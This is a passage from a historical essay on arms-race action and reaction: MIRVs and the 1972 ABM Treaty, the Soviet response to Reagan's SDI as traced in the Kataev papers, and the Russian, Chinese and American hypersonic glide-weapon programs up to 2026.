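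MIRV was still partly a reaction to Soviet weapons. Many of the new targets were Soviet missile and air bases, so the Soviet missile build-up gave the United States a reason to want more warheads even if Galosh did not.

### The ABM Treaty

In 1969 Nixon replaced McNamara's light system with Safeguard, a plan for 12 sites, some of which would defend Minuteman silos. The Senate nearly stopped it that August in a tied vote, which Vice President Spiro Agnew broke. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, hoped to trade Safeguard for limits on Soviet missiles. In April 1970 their negotiators offered to let each side defend only its capital, and the Soviets said they were interested. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) suggests that Nixon and Kissinger had probably expected the Soviets to refuse, which would have helped them get money for Safeguard from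 Congress.

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow in May 1972, together with the SALT I freeze on missile launchers. The treaty allowed each country two sites, one for its capital and one for a missile field, with 200 interceptors in total. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site with 100 interceptors. The treaty banned defenses of a country's whole territory and ABMs based at sea, in the air or in space. It also banned giving anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop warheads, which addressed the fear that Tallinn had raised. The Soviets kept the Moscow system. The Americans finished a site in North Dakota, but it operated only from October 1975 to February 1976, when Congress stopped paying for it. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

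Kissinger told Congress that limiting ABMs would reduce the incentive to keep deploying offensive missiles. A country that faces no missile defense does not need extra warheads to get through one. But neither agreement limited MIRVs.

Gerard Smith, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued for a MIRV ban in the summer of 1969, before either side had deployed any. He warned that if negotiators left some weapons out, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels." His agency predicted that the Soviets could have eight warheads on each of their large SS-9 missiles by 1978.

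Kissinger opposed a MIRV ban, advising Nixon in May 1969 that it would leave the United States with too few warheads to retaliate after a Soviet first strike. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, finds that he also wanted to recover the nuclear superiority of the early 1960s. Congress was unwilling to pay for more missiles, so the United States could only seek a lead in technology. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads during the five-year freeze even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. He also said that confining the competition to technology gave the Americans "a significant advantage."

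Each American test had made a MIRV ban harder to negotiate. The Soviets had not tested a MIRV by 1972, and American officials argued that Moscow would never accept a ban that left only the United States with a proven design. That was probably true in 1972 but less obviously so in 1968, before the American tests, when nobody asked the Soviets whether they would accept a ban.

### Soviet MIRVs and the American silos

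The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVs in 1974. Of its three new missiles, the SS-17 carried four warheads, the SS-18 eight and the SS-19 six, while the American Minuteman III carried three. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn’t*, gives yearly figures from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official. The number of Soviet ICBMs with MIRVs rose from 10 in 1974 to 204 in 1976 and 426 in 1978. By then those missiles carried about 2,650 warheads, more than the 2,200 or so on the entire American ICBM force.

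The SALT I freeze had left the Soviets with more ICBMs than the Americans, and many of theirs were much larger. This had mattered little while each missile carried one warhead. Once both sides had MIRVs, the Soviets could put more warheads on their larger missiles than the Americans could put on theirs.

MIRVs also made striking first more advantageous. If an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo and every missile carries one, the attacker must use two missiles to destroy one. With ten warheads on each missile, one missile can destroy five. The United States had 1,054 silos, so an attack on all of them would have needed 2,108 warheads, or 211 such missiles. By the late 1970s, American officials and analysts often repeated a similar calculation, that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs with only 210 of their own 1,400.

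The calculation depended on the accuracy of Soviet missiles, which the Americans overestimated. Analysts estimated that the improved missiles the Soviets began testing in 1977 would land half their warheads within 220 to 280 meters of the target. According to Kataev's papers, the real distance was 350 to 400 meters. That difference made the missiles much less effective against hardened silos, and Podvig calculates that by 1991 the Soviets had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had attributed to them a decade earlier. American submarines and bombers would have survived an attack on the silos in any case.

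President Jimmy Carter responded by backing the MX, a large new missile with MIRVs. One plan would have moved each MX secretly among 23 shelters so the Soviets could not find it. The United States eventually put 50 MX missiles in old Minuteman silos, which it had feared the Soviets could destroy.

The case that American MIRVs caused the Soviet ones rests on dates and inference. Soviet designers began work on the SS-18 in 1969 and on the other two missiles in 1970, soon after the first American flight tests. The Russian analysts Alexei Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin think the American program pushed the Soviet Union to develop MIRVs. South Asian Voices' *Review of “The Impact of MIRVs and Counterforce Targeting”* finds their account compelling, but calls for separate research on how Moscow made its decisions.

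In Podvig's account, Soviet military and industrial leaders argued so bitterly over nuclear strategy around 1970 that people called the dispute the "small civil war." They had to choose between keeping vulnerable missiles that would be useful only in a first strike and building missiles that could survive an attack. They chose to build new missiles with multiple warheads and put them in hardened silos. Their existing silos were very weak, so they had good reason to fear accurate American warheads, but a force of large missiles in such silos would have needed strengthening even without American MIRVs. The American program probably explains the timing and the type of warhead better than it explains the decision to build new missiles.

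### Did limiting defenses slow the offense?

Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, use this history to argue against McNamara's theory. They argue that the United States gave up its missile defense because it expected the Soviets to respond by building fewer missiles, but the Soviets built faster. They quote Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

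William Odom, a former director of the National Security Agency, thought the ABM Treaty had enlarged the Soviet arsenal. He drew on comments by Nikolai Detinov, a Soviet general involved in arms control. In his view, the treaty spared the Soviets an expensive race in defenses, where the Americans were ahead, and they spent the savings on offense. The CIA had suggested a similar motive in 1973.

Trachtenberg and his co-authors are right that Kissinger's prediction failed. The Soviet Union added more than 2,000 ICBM warheads in the six years after it signed the treaty. But its three new missiles were already in development by 1970, so the treaty did not start the build-up, though it may have made the build-up easier to afford. Nobody knows how many warheads the Soviets would have wanted if they had also faced a dozen Safeguard sites.

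While the United States limited its defenses, it was putting MIRVs on its Minuteman and Poseidon missiles, and it had tested MIRVs before the Soviets did. A Soviet planner in 1973 would have seen American warheads multiplying, so the 1970s are not evidence of how Moscow would have responded to restraint in both offense and defense. A 1995 study for the Pentagon by John Hines and two co-authors, which Trachtenberg and colleagues cite, fits this reading better than their own. Hines and his co-authors concluded that the Soviets did respond to American advances in technology, while the needs of Soviet defense factories largely determined how many weapons were built.

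Both sides stopped building missile defenses. The Soviets had begun cutting back the Moscow system in about 1968, four years before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and CIA analysts thought the Soviets had probably realized that a large enough attack would overwhelm it. American offensive missiles had helped discourage a Soviet defense, and the treaty then kept either government from trying again on a national scale.

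## Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative and the Soviet response, 1983 to 1991

In a speech on March 23, 1983, eleven years after the ABM Treaty, President Ronald Reagan proposed a new search for a nationwide missile defense. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) called on American scientists to find a way to stop Soviet missiles before they landed, which would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." He expected the work to take decades, promised to stay within the treaty and said the United States wanted no military superiority. He also promised to keep modernizing American offensive forces and admitted that defenses paired with such forces "can be viewed as fostering an aggressive policy."

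The program, widely called Star Wars, became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in January 1984. It funded research on lasers, particle beams and interceptors, much of it for use in space. In his directive establishing SDI, Reagan cited "growing concern over a potential Soviet breakout" from the ABM Treaty, so the program was partly meant to forestall a rival. The journalist David Hoffman, in *Mutually Assured Misperception on SDI*, concludes that this concern was exaggerated. The concern rested partly on a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviets broke the treaty by building the radar so far inland, but they built it to give early warning of an attack, not to direct interceptors.

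In October 1985 Reagan said the Soviets might have an advanced defense in space by the end of the century. A year later, Soviet officials estimated in a secret briefing paper that their country was four or five years behind the United States in space-based defenses, and that nobody would deploy a full system before 2010. Historian David Holloway published a translation of the paper in *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*.

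### Why Moscow saw preparation for a first strike

The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, answered Reagan within days in an interview with *Pravda*. The American ambassador, Hartman, reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that Andropov had accused the United States of wanting to be able to strike first and leave the Soviet Union unable to strike back.

The charge made sense even if the defense worked badly. Suppose the Soviet Union had 8,000 warheads and an American defense could stop 800. If the Soviets fired everything, 7,200 warheads would get through and the defense would be almost useless. If American missiles had already destroyed nine-tenths of the Soviet force on the ground, only 800 would be left and the defense might stop them all. American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet defenses in 1983, judging that Soviet leaders would have little confidence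 in stopping a full American attack but would value their defenses against a weakened retaliation.

Soviet officials also worried that the new weapons, which they called "space-strike weapons," could attack targets on the ground. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, argues that historians have paid too little attention to this fear. In June 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, who had taken power that March, wrote to Reagan that lasers in orbit could carry out a disarming first strike "practically instantly." A month earlier, two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, had calculated that lasers powerful enough for missile defense could burn down a city in minutes. Physicists who briefed the State Department in 1986 agreed that such attacks were technically possible but thought lasers would be ineffective against missile silos and much less useful than nuclear weapons.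 They saw no reason for the United States to negotiate separate limits on the lasers. Reagan told Gorbachev that striking the ground was not the purpose of SDI, but Gorbachev had already written that each side judges a weapon by its capabilities.

### The Kataev papers

Historians can study the Soviet response to SDI through records from inside the Soviet government, whereas they have to infer the reasons for the Soviet missile build-up of the 1960s largely from dates and budgets. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig (2017) reconstructs the response to SDI from official documents, most of them from the papers of Vitalii Kataev. Kataev had designed missiles in Ukraine before joining the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee in 1974. He became deputy head of the department that oversaw the defense industry, and he helped coordinate arms control policy.

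Kataev kept notebooks on weapons and meetings and collected thousands of pages of documents. He died in 2001, and the Hoover Institution at Stanford now holds 20 boxes of his papers, according to Porfirenko's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (2007). In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Kataev Archive* (2009), Hoffman warns that the papers are neither comprehensive nor systematic, and that some are fragments or drafts. Because Kataev worked closely with the weapons ministries, his papers probably reveal more about the ministries' plans than about Gorbachev's private thinking.

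The papers include agendas from the third quarter of 1983 for about 20 meetings of the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons work. None of the agendas has an item on Reagan's proposal. Soviet leaders were more worried about the Pershing II, a fast American missile soon to arrive in Western Europe, and told the builders of the Moscow missile defense to make it able to intercept Pershings.

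The commission asked a group under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess beam weapons. The group thought even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet engineers had some experience of the difficulty from Terra-3, a missile-defense laser program that the government ended in 1978 after the lasers proved too weak to destroy warheads.

Moscow paid more attention after January 1985, when Reagan described SDI in his second inaugural address as a global shield. The KGB told its agents to find out all they could about it. Kataev's office was soon receiving about ten cables a day on military and political matters, and 30 to 40 percent of them concerned SDI or missile defense. Many agents just forwarded press clippings. Kataev thought the agents and the military analysts overestimated the threat because they were so afraid of underestimating it.

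### The programs of July 1985

On July 15, 1985, the Soviet leadership approved two large research programs that together formed a symmetric response to SDI. D-20, under the Ministry of Radio Industry, covered ground-based missile defenses. SK-1000, under the Ministry of General Machine Building, covered space-based defenses and anti-satellite weapons. Gorbachev's government wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case it needed a multilayered defense, but did not commit to deploying any of it.

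Much of the package was old. The main project in D-20 was the A-135, a new defense for Moscow that the government had first approved in 1978. SK-1000 included nearly every Soviet rocket and satellite program, as well as the Mir space station and a copy of the American space shuttle. Podvig thinks the ministry included these programs to make their funding more secure. According to Hoffman, the estimated cost was tens of billions of rubles, though some of the projects were obsolete or close to being abandoned.

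The 1986 briefing paper, by contrast, states that the Soviet Union had begun work on space-strike systems later than the United States, "as a responsive measure." The paper was written for Soviet leaders, not the public. But Soviet work on such weapons began in the 1970s, so if it was a response to the Americans, it was a response to something earlier than SDI.

### Skif and Kontakt

Skif was a Soviet plan, begun in 1976, to put a laser in orbit that could destroy satellites. By 1984 it had produced no hardware because nobody had a laser suitable for space. That summer the ministry ordered a demonstration spacecraft carrying a different laser, which could not have attacked satellites. Podvig finds no direct evidence that SDI prompted this order. A more likely reason is that Energiya, a rocket big enough to carry the spacecraft, was nearly ready. SDI probably did make it easier for the industry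 to ask for money.

The July 1985 decisions certainly sped up Skif. The industry now had to fly a spacecraft as early as 1986, even if it was mostly a mockup. By the time it was ready, Gorbachev was trying to persuade Reagan to keep weapons tests out of space, and in February 1987 Soviet officials canceled the experiments that looked like such tests. The 80-ton spacecraft took off on May 15, 1987, but because of a guidance fault it fired its engines while facing the wrong way and fell into the Pacific. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

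Kontakt, a Soviet anti-satellite rocket for the MiG-31 fighter, was a direct reaction to an American weapon. The United States was developing a similar rocket that a fighter could launch at a satellite, and tested it on January 21 and November 13, 1984. The Soviet government approved Kontakt on November 27, two weeks after the November test. That is too little time to plan such a weapon, so the designers probably had a proposal waiting. They justified it by arguing that the Soviet Union needed whatever the Americans had.

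The clearest case of action and reaction in these years involved an American anti-satellite rocket that was not part of SDI. In August 1983 Andropov announced that the Soviet Union would unilaterally stop testing its own anti-satellite weapon. The United States went on to test its fighter-launched rocket, which first hit a satellite in September 1985. The Soviets kept to their moratorium on tests but continued to develop new weapons.

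### Cheaper answers after Reykjavik

The most obvious way to overwhelm a missile defense was to add warheads. Kataev recorded a proposal to put 38 on each SS-18 missile instead of the usual 10, but Gorbachev rejected it. Gorbachev tried to talk Reagan out of SDI.

Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik, Iceland, on October 11 and 12, 1986. Gorbachev offered to halve both sides' strategic weapons and to remove the longer-range Soviet and American intermediate-range missiles from Europe, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. In return, he wanted SDI research confined to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, and the talks collapsed.

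Two days later the Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body, asked the military and the defense industry to work faster on ways to defeat an American defense. This led to two programs of asymmetric responses, which the leadership approved in the summer of 1987. One, Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), was meant to make missiles harder to stop. Its engineers studied engines that burned out sooner, leaving a defense less time to attack the rising missile, and missiles that spun so that a laser could not keep heating the same spot. They also considered giving the SS-18 eight separate second stages, so that one missile would become eight targets early in its flight.

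The other program, Kontseptsiya-R, included Kontakt and other weapons for attacking the satellites on which SDI would depend. Soviet officials estimated that Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. These estimates explain why Soviet leaders lost interest in building their own version of SDI, but they do not show how much an American defense would have cost.

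Albatros also began as a way around SDI. It was an ICBM carrying a boost-glide vehicle, which a rocket lifts to high speed and which then carries its warhead through the upper atmosphere, gliding and maneuvering. By staying in the atmosphere for most of its flight, the vehicle would avoid detection and pass beneath defenses in space. The government approved the project on February 9, 1987. Its design bureau, NPO Mashinostroyeniya, was the only Soviet missile bureau without an ICBM in development, and Podvig writes that Albatros was its way to get one. SDI was the justification and may have shaped the design, but the bureau would have been looking for a new missile anyway.

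The table, based on Podvig's study, traces six of the Soviet programs to the end of the Soviet period, and one of them slightly beyond it.

| Program | What it was | Start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skif | Laser in orbit for attacking satellites | 1976 | Work stopped by September 1987 |
| A-135 | Ground-based defense of Moscow | 1978 | Experimental service from December 1989 |
| IS-MU | Upgrade of an older ground-launched ASAT | 1984 or earlier | In service from April 1991 to August 1993 |
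| Kontakt | ASAT launched from a fighter | November 1984 | No flight tests of the interceptor |
| Naryad-V | ASAT launched on an SS-19 missile | 1985 | One test flight, in November 1990 |
| Albatros | ICBM with a glide vehicle | February 1987 | Missile ended in 1989; vehicle flew twice in 1990 |

The Soviet Union never deployed the Protivodeystviye countermeasures. They were plans in case arms control failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty, and the next generation of missiles, which could have used them, was not due until the mid-1990s. Russia later revived one of the countermeasures, the glide vehicle.

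### Did SDI help to end the Cold War?

Many of Reagan's admirers believe SDI won the Cold War, either because the Soviet Union ruined itself trying to keep up or because its leaders saw that they could not and gave in.

Podvig finds no sign that SDI or the Soviet response added substantially to the burden on the Soviet economy. The costliest projects, such as the Moscow defense and the Energiya rocket, were under way before 1983, and most of the others never got beyond research on paper. Soviet military accounts are too unreliable to settle the matter, so Podvig relied mainly on what the Soviets built and flew. That method could miss some spending, but a crash program on the American scale would have been hard to overlook. The United States spent more than $60 billion on SDI by the end of the century without producing a working system, according to the Center for History and New Media's *Primary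 Sources*.

The claim that SDI frightened Soviet leaders has better support. Days before Reykjavik, Gorbachev told the Politburo that without an agreement, "We will be drawn into an arms race that is beyond our strength." He added that the Soviet Union would lose because it was already at its limit. He was speaking in private and had little reason to exaggerate Soviet weakness to his colleagues. Podvig (2013) maintains that the cost of the arms race was a very low priority for the leadership at that time, and that they feared the nuclear build-up itself. That is hard to reconcile with Gorbachev's words. SDI may have cost the Soviet Union little because Gorbachev thought a race would be ruinous and refused to enter one.

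But Soviet fear of SDI probably did not produce the concessions that followed. At Reykjavik Gorbachev offered deep cuts in exchange for limits on SDI, and withdrew the offer when he could not get them. In early 1987 he stopped making a treaty on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI. That December in Washington he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated those missiles without limiting SDI. By then he was telling Reagan that SDI was a waste of money and would not work. If fear of SDI had been his main reason for making concessions, he should have become less willing to make them as the fear faded.

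In *The Strategic Defense Initiative and the End of the Cold War*, Lazzari (2008) thinks that SDI gave Gorbachev a strong incentive to negotiate, but that Gorbachev also faced a growing economic crisis and pressures at home, and would most likely have sought to end the Cold War even without SDI.

Podvig argues that SDI provoked new weapons and delayed arms control. The new weapons were few, and only some of them owed much to SDI. The evidence for delay is stronger. Soviet military and industrial leaders told Gorbachev that he could not cut missiles while SDI went ahead, and Podvig argues that Gorbachev wanted limits on SDI partly to restrain his own defense industry. Westwick finds that Soviet opposition lasted longer than most accounts allow. Moscow did not stop tying SDI to the talks on long-range weapons until 1989, and even then Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze acted without the approval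 of the agencies that usually decided such matters.

Moscow could have stopped tying arms reductions to limits on SDI sooner. Andrei Sakharov, just back from internal exile, publicly urged it to do so in February 1987, and the INF Treaty followed within the year. The delay was therefore partly a Soviet choice, though one made in response to SDI.

Hoffman believes that the Soviet Union collapsed from internal causes, which would mean SDI mattered little to the outcome. Most of the evidence suggests that SDI also had little effect on Soviet weapons, since Moscow hardly planned for it before 1985 and then largely repackaged what it already had. SDI mattered more in the negotiations, where it was one of the main subjects at the Geneva summit in 1985 and the issue Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on at Reykjavik.

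Reagan would probably have lost little by agreeing at Reykjavik to keep SDI in the laboratory for ten years. By 1989 American officials had recognized that beam weapons were still far off, and SDI turned to small rocket interceptors. Gorbachev had come to Reykjavik with the Politburo's approval to cut strategic weapons in half, but he did not yet control his Defense Ministry. He did not remove its senior officials until 1987, so it is uncertain how quickly he could have carried out such large cuts.

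## Hypersonic weapons in the United States, Russia and China

The Soviet Union's Albatros project of 1987, a reply to SDI, included a glide vehicle. Russia put its descendant, Avangard, on combat duty in December 2019, and China deployed a shorter-range glide weapon at about the same time. The United States had flown its own glider in 2010 but still had no glide weapon, and it began spending heavily to catch up. Russian and Chinese officials justify their programs mainly by citing American missile defenses, while American officials cite Russian and Chinese missiles.

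### How a boost-glide vehicle flies

Hypersonic means at least five times the speed of sound (Mach 5), or about a mile a second. Ordinary long-range missiles have flown that fast since the 1950s. A glide vehicle differs because it can maneuver after it leaves its rocket, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

Once the rocket burns out, only gravity acts on a ballistic warhead until it reenters the atmosphere, so a computer that has tracked it briefly can calculate where it will land. An interceptor can then fly to a point ahead of it on its path.

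A boost-glide vehicle also starts on a rocket, but usually on a flatter path. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, describes the plan for Albatros in *Hypersonic Threats* (2016). An SS-19 missile would lift the vehicle to 80 or 90 kilometers, where it would turn gently back toward the earth and glide the rest of the way. The vehicle has no engine. Its shape generates lift in the thin air, much as a wing does, and the vehicle can use that lift to turn.

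A hypersonic cruise missile is powered for its whole flight. A rocket brings it up to speed, and then a scramjet takes over, burning fuel in air that moves through the engine faster than sound. The altitude in this table comes from Heller's *Hypersonic Weapons and International Law* (2026).

| | Ballistic warhead | Boost-glide vehicle | Hypersonic cruise missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine after the launch rocket | None | None | Scramjet |
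| Path | High arc, mostly through space | Mostly through the upper atmosphere | 20 to 30 km up |
| Can it turn? | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Examples | Minuteman III | Avangard, DF-17, Dark Eagle, ARRW | Russia's Tsirkon |

Flying low helps a glider because the earth's curvature hides it from radar until it is close to its target. A radar at the target could detect a ballistic warhead 1,000 kilometers up from about 3,300 kilometers away, but a glider 50 kilometers up from only about 800. At five kilometers a second, that leaves less than three minutes of warning instead of about eleven. American satellites would probably detect the rocket's launch in either case, but they could not show where the glider was going. A ten-degree turn 2,000 kilometers from the target would shift the point of impact about 350 kilometers to one side, roughly the distance from New York to Washington. The glider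 also passes beneath the long-range American interceptors, which hit their targets in space.

These advantages shrink near the target. Air resistance can heat the surface of a hypersonic weapon above 2,000°C, and each turn slows the weapon, as Arie (2026) notes in *Latest Trends in Hypersonic Weapons*. Dvorkin thinks the Albatros vehicle would have slowed enough near the end of its flight for American Patriot missiles to hit it. A glider is therefore most useful against a defense that tries to cover a whole country from a few sites, and less useful against a battery next to the target.

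On March 18, 2022, Russia destroyed an underground arms depot in Ukraine with a Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile with a claimed top speed of Mach 10. Heller calls this the first known use of a hypersonic weapon in combat. Ukraine has since shot down several Kinzhals, and Arie reports that it made others less accurate by jamming their satellite navigation or feeding them false signals. These failures prove that speed alone does not protect a missile, but they reveal little about Avangard, because the Kinzhal does not make a long glide as Avangard does. Russia's strike on the city of Dnipro in November 2024 with the Oreshnik, a missile with six warheads, also reveals little about Avangard, since there are only suggestions that those warheads can glide.

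### Did the treaty withdrawal cause Avangard?

In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defenses. He wanted protection against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, and said that Russia was no longer an enemy. The treaty ended on June 13, 2002.

Russia reacted mildly at first to the U.S. withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In September 2001, before the withdrawal was announced, Russian officials had sent mixed signals about what it would lead to, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Sends Conflicting Messages on Missile Defenses* (2001). After the announcement, President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a 1993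 agreement that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. START II had never taken effect, so Russia kept missiles it might otherwise have had to scrap or convert.

Putin later blamed the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for Russia's new weapons and for the arms race as a whole. In his annual address on March 1, 2018, he asked what Russia had done about American missile defense "apart from protests and warnings," and presented Avangard and other new weapons as the answer (TASS, *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*). In September 2020 he said the withdrawal had forced Russia to start developing hypersonic weapons (TASS, *Work on Avangard complex comparable to USSR nuclear project*). A year later he said the arms race had begun with the withdrawal (TASS, *Arms race underway after US withdrawal from Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, says Putin*).

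Russia's work began before 2002. Most of the early dates in the next table come from Podvig, who traced the vehicle's flights in *Russian hypersonic vehicle* (2014) using Kataev's notes. The report of a revival in the 1990s comes from CSIS, a Washington research institute, and the deployment date comes from The Moscow Times (2019).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1987 | The Soviet government approves Albatros |
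| February and March 1990 | Two test flights of the glide vehicle |
| Mid-1990s | The design bureau reportedly revives the project |
| 2001, probably June | Unannounced test flight |
| December 2001 | Bush announces the withdrawal |
| June 2002 | The ABM Treaty ends |
| February 18, 2004 | Test flight from Baikonur to Kamchatka, which the Kremlin publicizes |
| About March 2009 | Project 4202, which produced Avangard, apparently begins formally |
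| 2016 and 2018 | Successful tests |
| December 27, 2019 | Avangard goes on combat duty |

Gerbert Yefremov, the designer who ran the project, dates its start even earlier. In October 2020, weeks after Putin's remark, he told TASS that his bureau had begun work on Avangard in 1985 in response to SDI. He said test flights continued until the early 2000s and trials of a combat version followed the American withdrawal.

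The 2001 flight is the best evidence against Putin's version, because it came about six months before Bush's announcement. It isn't conclusive. Congress had made a national missile defense official policy in 1999 and Bush had campaigned for one, so Russian engineers may have been preparing for a withdrawal they expected. Chatham House, the British research institute, holds that Russia resurrected Albatros after the withdrawal. This is consistent with the earlier flights if the bureau kept a small project alive and the government decided only later to pay for a weapon.

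If the withdrawal did prompt that decision, it did so slowly. Almost seven years passed between the end of the treaty and the 2009 contract, whereas the Soviet government had approved its Kontakt anti-satellite rocket two weeks after an American test. Russia was also much richer by 2009 and could afford projects it had underfunded in the 1990s.

Avangard makes little sense as an answer to the defense that the United States actually built. By the end of 2017 that defense had 44 long-range interceptors, while Russia could deploy up to 1,550 warheads under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. An SS-19 can carry six ordinary warheads but reportedly only one Avangard. Russia would therefore get more warheads through by using the glider only if it expected the defense to stop more than five ordinary warheads out of six. Forty-four interceptors could not do that against a full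 Russian attack. (The sacrifice is smaller than it looks, since under a limit on warheads Russia could put the other five on different missiles.)

The Moscow Times (2020) described Avangard as relatively cheap insurance in case the United States made missile defense work some decades in the future, with little effect on the balance in the meantime. The same worst-case planning led the United States to prepare for a Soviet defense that existed only around Moscow. Russia also had other reasons to build Avangard. The bureau had wanted a missile of its own since the 1980s. Brookings' *Putin on the nukes* points out that Putin gave his speech shortly before a presidential election, aimed it mainly at Russians and had little to offer them at home. Some American analysts also note that Avangard could hit important targets quickly in a first strike, which would make it useful even if the United States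 had no defenses.

The withdrawal did not cause the program, but it probably helped turn an experimental vehicle into a deployed weapon. Nobody has the minutes or notebooks from Putin's government that would show how much it mattered. If the treaty had survived, the bureau would very likely have gone on testing but would have had a weaker case for deployment.

### China's two reasons

By Dvorkin's count, China tested a glide vehicle six times in just under two years, starting in 2014. American officials called the vehicle the WU-14, and it is now known as the DF-ZF. It rides on the DF-17, a medium-range missile in service since 2020. Estimates of its range run from 1,500 to 2,500 kilometers.

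One of the two motives Heller gives for the Chinese program is the fear that the United States would strike first and then use its defenses to stop the surviving missiles. Soviet leaders had the same fear about SDI, and Russian officials still have it, but it is more reasonable in China. China's arsenal is much smaller, so a defense too small to matter against Russia might matter a good deal against China. Suppose China had 100 warheads that could reach the United States and an American strike destroyed 80 of them. The United States could then aim two of its 44 interceptors at each of the remaining 20.

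China's other motive is to be able to keep American forces away from Taiwan and the South China Sea. Those forces depend on bases and ships with their own missile defenses.

The DF-17 serves only the second purpose. It can reach American bases in Japan and South Korea but not the United States, so it cannot help China retaliate against American cities. The ABM Treaty did not limit regional defenses such as Patriot, and China was not a party to it. China would probably have built the DF-17 even if Bush had kept the treaty.

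A test in 2021 fits the first motive better. China reportedly used a rocket to put a glide vehicle into orbit, then brought it down before it had completed a full circle of the earth, a technique called fractional orbital bombardment. The Soviet Union once had a similar system without the glider. If China feared the American interceptors, a weapon like this could avoid them by approaching the United States over the South Pole. American early-warning systems mainly cover the north.

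A single test does not show that a weapon has been deployed. Heller thinks China has almost certainly put a glide vehicle on an ICBM already, but the Congressional Research Service reports only that an American general seemed to confirm that one Chinese ICBM, the DF-41, could carry one. Most of China's publicly known hypersonic weapons are suited to a war in the western Pacific. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China showed the DF-17 along with newer missiles for launch from ships, submarines and aircraft.

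China may also have been reacting to American gliders, since a fast conventional weapon could threaten its missile bases. The only evidence for this is that China's first tests came a few years after the American ones. Dvorkin thought the Chinese vehicle almost fully reproduced the design and flight path of Albatros, which would mean that China borrowed from a Soviet response to SDI.

### From Prompt Global Strike to Dark Eagle

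In the early 2000s the Pentagon wanted to be able to hit any target on earth within about an hour without using a nuclear weapon. The American hypersonic program began with this plan, called Conventional Prompt Global Strike, and at first had little to do with Russian or Chinese gliders. Lockheed Martin began work on a glider for the program, the HTV-2, in 2003. On its first flight, in 2010, the HTV-2 reached Mach 20 and then spun out of control. On the second, in 2011, controllers lost contact after about nine minutes. The Pentagon continued its research, but for years it did not treat a hypersonic weapon as urgent.

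Dvorkin reports that many Russian officials believed the American hypersonic work would let the United States disarm Russia without using nuclear weapons. He thought this absurd. The United States already had more than 4,000 cruise missiles and could not disarm Russia with those, he argued, because enough Russian missiles would survive to retaliate, and thousands of gliders would cost too much. Still, an American weapon meant for small, urgent strikes had given Russian planners another threat to cite besides missile defense.

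Russian and Chinese progress then revived the American program. Heller attributes the revival to a worry that the two countries' lead would help them seize territory from American allies while holding off American forces. After Putin's March 2018 speech, President Donald Trump said that the arms race was "getting out of control," but that the United States would never let anyone have anything close to what it had, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears*. Army Recognition's *US Army to deploy first operational Dark Eagle hypersonic missile* (2026) reports that the Army's glide weapon, Dark Eagle, has received more than $12 billion since 2018.

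The Pentagon cut its request for all hypersonic weapons from $6.9 billion in fiscal year 2025 to $3.9 billion in 2026, and gave no total for 2027.

The US Army's Dark Eagle hypersonic missile was due in 2023. In November 2026 Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who runs the Army's missile programs, declared the first battery "fully fielded," according to Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General*. A battery has four launchers with two missiles each. The Army had activated another battery in Washington state in December 2025 to give commanders in the Indo-Pacific new options, according to Sweitzer's *Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon System Battery activates on Joint Base Lewis-McChord* (2025). But the Pentagon's testing office did not expect to have enough data to judge the missile's effectiveness until early 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's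 *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026).

The Air Force has its own glider, the Air-Launched Rapid Response Weapon (ARRW), which a B-52 bomber can carry. The Air Force nearly dropped the program in 2023 after failed tests, but on September 29, 2026, it gave Lockheed Martin a $694 million contract to start production. It announced the contract on October 26 without disclosing how many missiles it was buying or when they would arrive (Harper (2026), in *Air Force launches next phase of hypersonic missile program*).

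### An answer or a match?

Mark Gunzinger, a former Pentagon official, told Harper that China had "stolen a march" on the United States and that the ARRW contract would help the Americans catch up. He also made a separate argument based on the targets American forces need to hit, chiefly mobile missile launchers and command posts that might move before a slower missile arrived.

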